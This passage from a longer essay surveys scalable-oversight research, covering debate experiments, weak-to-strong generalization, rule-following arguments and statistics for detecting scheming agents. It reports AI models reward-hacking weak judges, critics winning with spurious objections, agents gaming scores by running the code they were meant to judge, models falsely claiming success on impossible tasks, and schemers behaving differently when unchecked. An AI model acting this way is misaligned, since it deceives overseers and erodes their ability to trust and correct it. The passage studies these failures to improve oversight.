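Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favor evidence for what one already believes. A person who looks up one of GPT-4's claims and finds it true may start to trust its conclusion as well. The same web pages may instead mislead both people and AI models. Comparing these participants with people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer would help to separate the two explanations, but there were only ten such people. Those ten also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored higher than all 106 other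 participants, and two scored lower than nearly all of them. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved both good and bad researchers closer to GPT-4's own score.

In another experiment, 192 people could question GPT-3.5 about similar problems. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's own answers were right 75% of the time. Half of these people first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong, where an overseer is most useful. This last result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

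These results were less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that people chatting with a model outperformed both the people alone and the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who reached the right answer had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6). They suspect that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 70% of the rest right, this strategy gives

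0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79

or 79%, without anyone examining an argument. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person does. But people may also have talked longer about harder questions, and the reading-comprehension questions in the same study showed no such pattern. The reanalysis is therefore a reason to trust the earlier result less, not proof that it came from deference. In the version published as *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia and colleagues caution that their own disappointing results concern simple methods and say little about scalable oversight in general.

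### Training debaters against a judge

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win. Such training gives a model thousands of chances to learn what misleads a judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution eight times without an answer key, and the solver's reward was the share of favorable verdicts. The reward kept rising during training, but after a while the solutions became less accurate. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns more reward without doing the task better.

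The researchers then added a critic, played by the same model as the solver, which argued that the solution was wrong. If six of the eight verdicts favored the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed tied to correctness for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on the right answers. The accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the extra two points because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

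This success depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favored longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

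No person judged these debates. A word limit helps counter a judge's tendency to overrate long answers, but people may have weaknesses that nobody has thought to guard against.

### Errors that follow a pattern

People make systematic errors too, meaning errors that follow a pattern instead of varying at random. Suppose that one agent in 100 schemes, and that a test flags 90% of schemers and 10% of harmless agents. If the test flags an agent, how likely is it to be a schemer? Many people say about 90%. But out of 10,000 agents, the test would flag 90 of the 100 schemers and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so the chance is

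90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 8%

A debater who knew about this common mistake could win by steering the argument to such a question.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, explains where such errors would matter. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside a sealed data center. The company would train the agent by debate, with a model imitating human judges.

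The argument assumes good human input, meaning that the judges' verdicts reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they are asked in debates. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, but systematic errors would not. So the company would have to show that people's verdicts have limited systematic error "with respect to reality", and that the imitation has limited systematic error with respect to those verdicts.

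To check people's verdicts, the company could run trial debates in mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers. In subjects without known answers, it could at least look for familiar biases. The researchers don't know how low the error rate must be, and they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They restrict the agent to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgments, where they expect people to be less biased. They also suggest letting debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong.

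In 2026, Voudouris, Witte and Akata called for work on judge hacking and argued that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro and colleagues, the three proposed diverse juries as a remedy and warned that larger juries would not help if the members shared a bias. Consistent with that warning, panels of seven identical AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. The human votes were more promising. But Voudouris and colleagues also want to know how juries perform in the worst case, on the claims where a skilled debater could most easily mislead them. The debaters in the 2026 experiment defended fixed statements, so they could not look for such claims.

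### Allowing for errors nobody can locate

UK AISI has proposed a form of debate that could tolerate some systematic human errors even if nobody knows where they are. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, may replace the human answers to up to that fraction of questions with any answers he likes. If ε is 1% and there are a million questions, he can replace 10,000 answers. If Alice would win whichever answers he replaced, she did not win because of human errors within that limit.

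This protection has a serious drawback, because a single unfavorable answer is enough to defeat a contract. Bob could therefore defeat every contract, however good. Arguments that still hold despite a few mistakes would work better.

It is also unclear which questions the 1% refers to. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters might steer toward strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. A commenter on the proposal raised the opposite worry, that if the 1% is measured over a very wide range of questions, those that bear on any one claim may make up much less than 1%. Bob could then rewrite all of them, and Alice would lose even when she was right. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters put to the judges, but they would still have to assume an error rate for those questions.

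Someone also asked in the comments how anyone could measure ε without an answer key. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which provide a rough check on everyone else's. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. That would give the largest allowance for error that still lets the system make progress, but people's actual error rate could be higher.

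### What counts as an error if people set the standard

If human judgment defines correctness, a systematic human error is hard even to describe. Suppose nearly everyone says the flagged agent is 90% likely to be scheming. The human-judgment oracle then returns 90%, and in the model Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, an answer built on that verdict is correct by definition. Buhl and colleagues avoid the problem because they only hypothesize that the full procedure would give true answers, and they measure human error against reality. Geoffrey Irving is an author of both papers, so the change is not just a difference between two schools of thought.

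Defenders of the human-judgment view can appeal to better-informed judgment. If the people who said 90% saw the calculation for 10,000 agents, most would presumably take back their answer. On this view, their first answer was wrong because it differs from the one they give with more help. The proposal to check ordinary judges against larger, more expert teams relies on the same kind of comparison.

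The answer key in the story experiment also came from people, who had read the stories without a time limit. When a question was ambiguous, the judge had to work out which answer its writer had marked as correct. Michael and colleagues point out that an AI system in real use would have no writer's answer to match. It would have to settle the ambiguity from the asker's situation and purposes.

But a defender also has to say which changes of mind count as improvements. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers gained information but became surer of wrong answers. If more information always improved judgment, their later judgments would be the better standard. The defender could say they needed a different kind of help, such as an expert explaining GPT-4's mistake. But the defender would then have to explain why the expert's explanation counts as help and GPT-4's does not, and "because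 the expert is right" would be circular.

A better answer is that people who hear both explanations, in either order, side with the expert and don't change their minds again. A debate might partly test this, and the test seems reasonable for a question about contract law.

The other views also have trouble with patterned errors. On Kripke's account, nobody is in a position to call the 90% answer wrong while everyone still gives it, though people can correct one another once some have learned the calculation. On the view that an answer is correct if it passes a check, the mathematics model without a critic seems to have been improving all along, because more and more of its solutions passed. A defender of that view could object that the check was unsuitable because it passed solutions with the wrong final answer, but this objection relies on a standard other than the check.

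The hardest case for the human-judgment view is an error that no amount of help removes. Suppose all the assessors of a new agent wrongly conclude that it isn't scheming, and no argument ever changes their minds. A defender of this view could count news of what the agent does next year as help. But that news would change the assessors' minds only because it reveals that the agent was scheming, which is the fact they had been wrong about.

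## Whether success on known answers justifies trust in unknown ones

Researchers are developing debate and similar methods for questions that nobody can answer independently, but they can count a judge's mistakes only on questions that somebody has already answered. They try to approximate the first case by using questions with known answers and putting the judge at a disadvantage, as people would be when overseeing a much more capable AI system.

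### Simulating a question that nobody can check

The simplest way is to hide information from the judge, as in the debates about science-fiction stories. Another is to use a real difference in expertise. For example, non-experts work with an AI system on a surgical question, and researchers compare their answers with surgeons' answers. Researchers call this design "sandwiching" because the model's expertise falls between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

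*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) warns that success on tests that are hard only because the judge lacks a text or can't search may not carry over to problems the judge can't understand. Reading a missing story removes the first kind of difficulty, but having every page of a proof helps little if the judge can't follow it. The paper also points out that most experiments record whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether the judge found the actual flaw. A judge who rejects bad medical arguments because they are clumsily written will accept a bad one that is written well. The paper therefore provides five sets of long solutions, on subjects from medicine to coding, in which experts either confirmed the reasoning or marked the errors.

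A third design replaces the human overseer with a weak AI model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. They then calculated how much of the gap the student had closed:

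performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time, and a strong model trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time. If a student, the same strong model trained on the teacher's labels, is right 75% of the time, it has recovered half the gap. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions. A student can outdo its teacher because it already knows a lot about the task, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. The results were much worse for predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, the task closest to real feedback training.

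Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their test may be too easy. GPT-4 had probably learned little about how small models make mistakes, but future models will have learned a great deal about how people make them, which may make it easier for those models to imitate their overseers (like the human simulator in the diamond vault). GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could do these tasks well, and there may be no such text for tasks beyond human ability. The researchers also checked their methods' results against the correct answers many times while improving the methods, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. They could not have told which version of a method to keep if nobody could check the answers.

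### Better scores and uneven transfer

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods. On a test about chat responses, they recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct labels. In five more days, the Claude agents recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse.

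In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. Performance improved by half a percentage point, which could be chance. They suspect that they set up the trial badly, but they also note that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, and each attempt received a score based on the hidden answers. The 97% therefore shows how well a search can go when an answer key guides it. Some agents found ways to score well without the weak teacher. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and another ran the code it was supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified these attempts.

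In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that students can also end up worse than their teachers, and often do when the test questions differ in kind from the training questions. They got better results by using several weak teachers and adjusting how much to rely on each during training.

Developers could instead train on easy questions, where people can supply correct answers, and hope that the ability carries over to hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of models to sort questions into ten levels of difficulty. They trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighboring levels and sometimes made a model worse at distant ones. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, poorly matched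 how difficult the questions were for models. A developer who moves gradually from questions people find easy to questions people find hard may therefore be making large jumps in difficulty for the model.

The training method also seems to matter. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to reproduce example answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods and found that practice on easy problems improved results on hard ones with every method except plain training to reproduce example answers. Accuracy still fell as the problems became more complex.

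### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose an AI system answers 30 yes-or-no questions, and experts can settle only 20 of them. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to answer all 30 that get those 20 right, and only one of them also gets the other ten right. A perfect score on the 20 fits all 1,024 equally well. Similarly, every sum Jones has done fits both addition and Kripke's quus.

If the tested questions are a random sample of those the system will face, a system that makes no mistakes on 1,000 of them probably has an error rate below 0.3%, by the same arithmetic as the random checks of the conference schedule. But if experts can settle 90% of the questions and the test uses only those, the system could get all of the remaining 10% wrong and still score perfectly, however large the test is.

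People need reason to think that the same process produced the tested and untested answers before they can trust the untested ones. An adding machine treats every column alike, whether or not anyone checks it, so a thousand correct columns are good evidence that the rest are correct. People have less reason to expect this consistency from a model that has learned to please its graders, because what pleases a grader may change when the grader can no longer check the answers.

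### Testing whether a model has learned the rule

Barman and colleagues use Kripke's argument to criticize how researchers evaluate models. Other people hold a speaker to a rule by continuing to correct mistakes, but researchers test a model only against a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". If someone gives a bizarre answer to a new sum, another person can object, but the benchmark contains no answer to that sum. So a high score shows that the model's answers match the recorded ones, but it doesn't establish that the model has learned the rule.

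Their addition experiments, in which accuracy collapsed beyond the trained lengths, show how sharply the two can come apart:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with each digit's column marked | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

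Someone who tested the Llama model only on numbers of up to 15 digits would have had no warning of what happens at 16. Marking the columns helped Qwen a lot, even though the marks show only how to line up the digits, not how to carry.

Barman and colleagues also tested abstraction, the ability to extract a general formula from one problem and use it on another. In one of 214 pairs of school problems, Janet has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the formula (a − b − c) × d, then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each, which comes to $3,485. Two Qwen models scored almost the same, 91.6% and 90.2%, when they solved the second problem in each pair directly. When they had to use their own formulas, the larger model scored 86.9% and the smaller one 72.0%. When the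 researchers extended the range of the quantities, the scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%.

Bad arithmetic may explain much of that last drop. The larger model wrote the correct formula for 191 problems. It applied the formula correctly to 181 of them with the original quantities, but to only 90 with the extended range. A model that writes the right formula and then miscalculates seems to be making a slip, like Smith when he forgets to carry, rather than following a quus-like rule.

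Another experiment gave the models a procedure for adding one column at a time and asked them to write out every step. The larger Qwen model got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. A grader who saw only the totals could easily have concluded that the model was following the procedure.

These models are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, and Barman and colleagues accept that tools or closer supervision may extend the range over which models succeed. The experiments are therefore poor evidence of how well current systems add, but better evidence that a model can score highly within the tested range and still fail just outside it.

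### Kripke's question and Hume's

David Hume asked what justifies people in expecting the future to resemble the past. Bread has always nourished people, but why expect it to do so tomorrow? Hume assumed that everyone knows what it would mean for bread to stop nourishing them. Kripke asked what makes one way of continuing a rule the right one. If a model adds well up to 15 digits, Hume would ask why anyone should expect it to give the correct sum at 16 digits, and Kripke would ask what makes a particular total correct.

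Barman and colleagues distinguish Hume's question from Kripke's, but their experiments mostly address Hume's, because they take ordinary addition as the standard. Scoring a test requires a standard, so no test could settle what the standard is. Even a complete answer to Kripke would not show that any model will add correctly tomorrow.

The contrast between a benchmark and continuing correction also matters less when nobody can check the answers. If nobody reads a 5,000-clause contract, correction by the community may be no better than a benchmark at establishing whether the AI's work on it is correct.

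Both questions arise for such a contract. Developers can test whether a model predicts court rulings it has never seen, but past rulings may not determine whether a week-long failure of the payment system is an "emergency". With scheming, the difficulty is mainly Hume's problem of induction. An agent either has a hidden objective or doesn't, and assessors want to know whether a test that caught earlier schemers will also catch a new one.

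### Harder tests, delayed answers and working products

The case for trust is stronger when developers keep making the tests harder. If an oversight method works on the hardest questions experts can settle this year, and again next year on harder ones, each step beyond what experts can check can be small. Results from Kordi and colleagues suggest that small steps are safer than large ones. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan of this kind, in which each AI agent helps to assess a slightly more capable successor. But small risks accumulate. If each of ten assessments independently has a 95% chance of being sound, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are.

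Researchers can also keep the answers secret until the systems have responded. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own mathematical research in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), expert referees graded 39 anonymous AI solutions to ten new problems, and seven of the problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor repairs. By October, the best system had solved nine out of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra had solved seven (First Proof, 2026). Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and it lost points for wrong answers, which gave it a reason to leave a problem blank.

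Solving a problem whose solution has never been public is much better evidence of ability than a high score on a published benchmark. But experts could judge all of these problems. Keeping the proof secret stops a system from copying it, but referees still have to read the AI's own proof, which may take a different route. In the second batch, one system solved a problem about random processes with an approach that was new to the referees and impressed them. Mohammed Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

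*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, a 2025 post, proposes a similar test for research in general. Developers would train agents on research questions where people can recognize good reasoning, leave out everything published after 2020, and see whether the agents forecast later events and rediscover later results. The agents would only have to reach better conclusions than people would without them. This is a sensible standard for someone who has to rely on either people or AI, though the post assumes that the agents don't start out seriously misaligned. A commenter objected that an agent might be able to tell original research from questions people already know how to grade, and that withholding enough knowledge to prevent this could cripple the agent.

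People can sometimes confirm a result without following the reasoning behind it. If an AI system designs a battery using calculations that nobody understands, engineers can build the battery and measure how long it lasts. But success confirms only what they measure. A battery that works well for a year may still catch fire in its fifth year, and the theory behind it may be wrong.

### Mistakes that survive review

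Bowkis and colleagues think that this kind of evidence is lacking for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. One reason is that review changes the mix of errors. Suppose a set of research reports contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. After review, 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones are left. Review has removed half the errors, but 90% of those left are the kind reviewers usually miss. Training agents to win the reviewers' approval repeats this selection many times.

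The second First Proof test shows something similar in mathematics, where the criteria are clear. Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI solutions often covered the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest steps. In some solutions, the AI wrote that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result. Expert referees caught these gaps, but a less expert reader could have taken the careful routine parts as a sign that the whole proof was careful.

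AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested. Misbehavior also seems to become more common as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. The developers could recognize these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible.

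A later test would expose many of the remaining errors, but fuzzy tasks often don't have one. Suppose developers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They can't grade such experiments reliably, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent could learn to do this perfectly and still know nothing about the kinds of dishonesty those tests miss. To check whether its skill carried over to designing experiments, the developers would have to grade those experiments, which they can't do reliably.

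Bowkis and colleagues still recommend testing methods on questions that experts can settle but non-experts can't, and on research completed after a model's training data ends. They disagree with the optimists mainly about how far success on such tests generalizes.

### Known schemers and unknown ones

The most encouraging evidence for the safety assessment comes from a later Anthropic experiment in which Claude looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy, in other models. The best fixes also worked on tests that Claude had not seen during its research, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Another trial was close to what an overseer would have to do with a stronger successor, because Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version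 that Anthropic released.

But Anthropic acknowledges that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment. The withheld tests were new to Claude, but people still knew how to write and score them. They are good evidence that the fixes work on more than particular test questions, and much weaker evidence that an agent will behave well when it thinks nobody can check.

A scheming agent may choose its behavior based on whether anyone will check its answer. With long sums, whether anyone checks is incidental, because the method for adding a column of numbers is the same either way.

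Assessors could try to make up for this with more tests, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that the results may share an assumption. Suppose the assessors begin with a 50% chance that the agent is scheming. They run ten tests, each of which always clears a harmless agent and clears a schemer half the time. If the tests are independent and the agent passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to

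1 / (1 + 2^10) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets every schemer pass. A schemer's chance of passing all ten is then 0.05 + 0.95/2^10, or about 5.1%, and the chance that an agent with ten passes is scheming is

0.051 / (1 + 0.051) ≈ 4.9%

This estimate is about fifty times the first. A thousand more tests with the same possible flaw would leave it at about 4.8%. One test without that flaw, which a schemer would also pass half the time, would roughly halve it.
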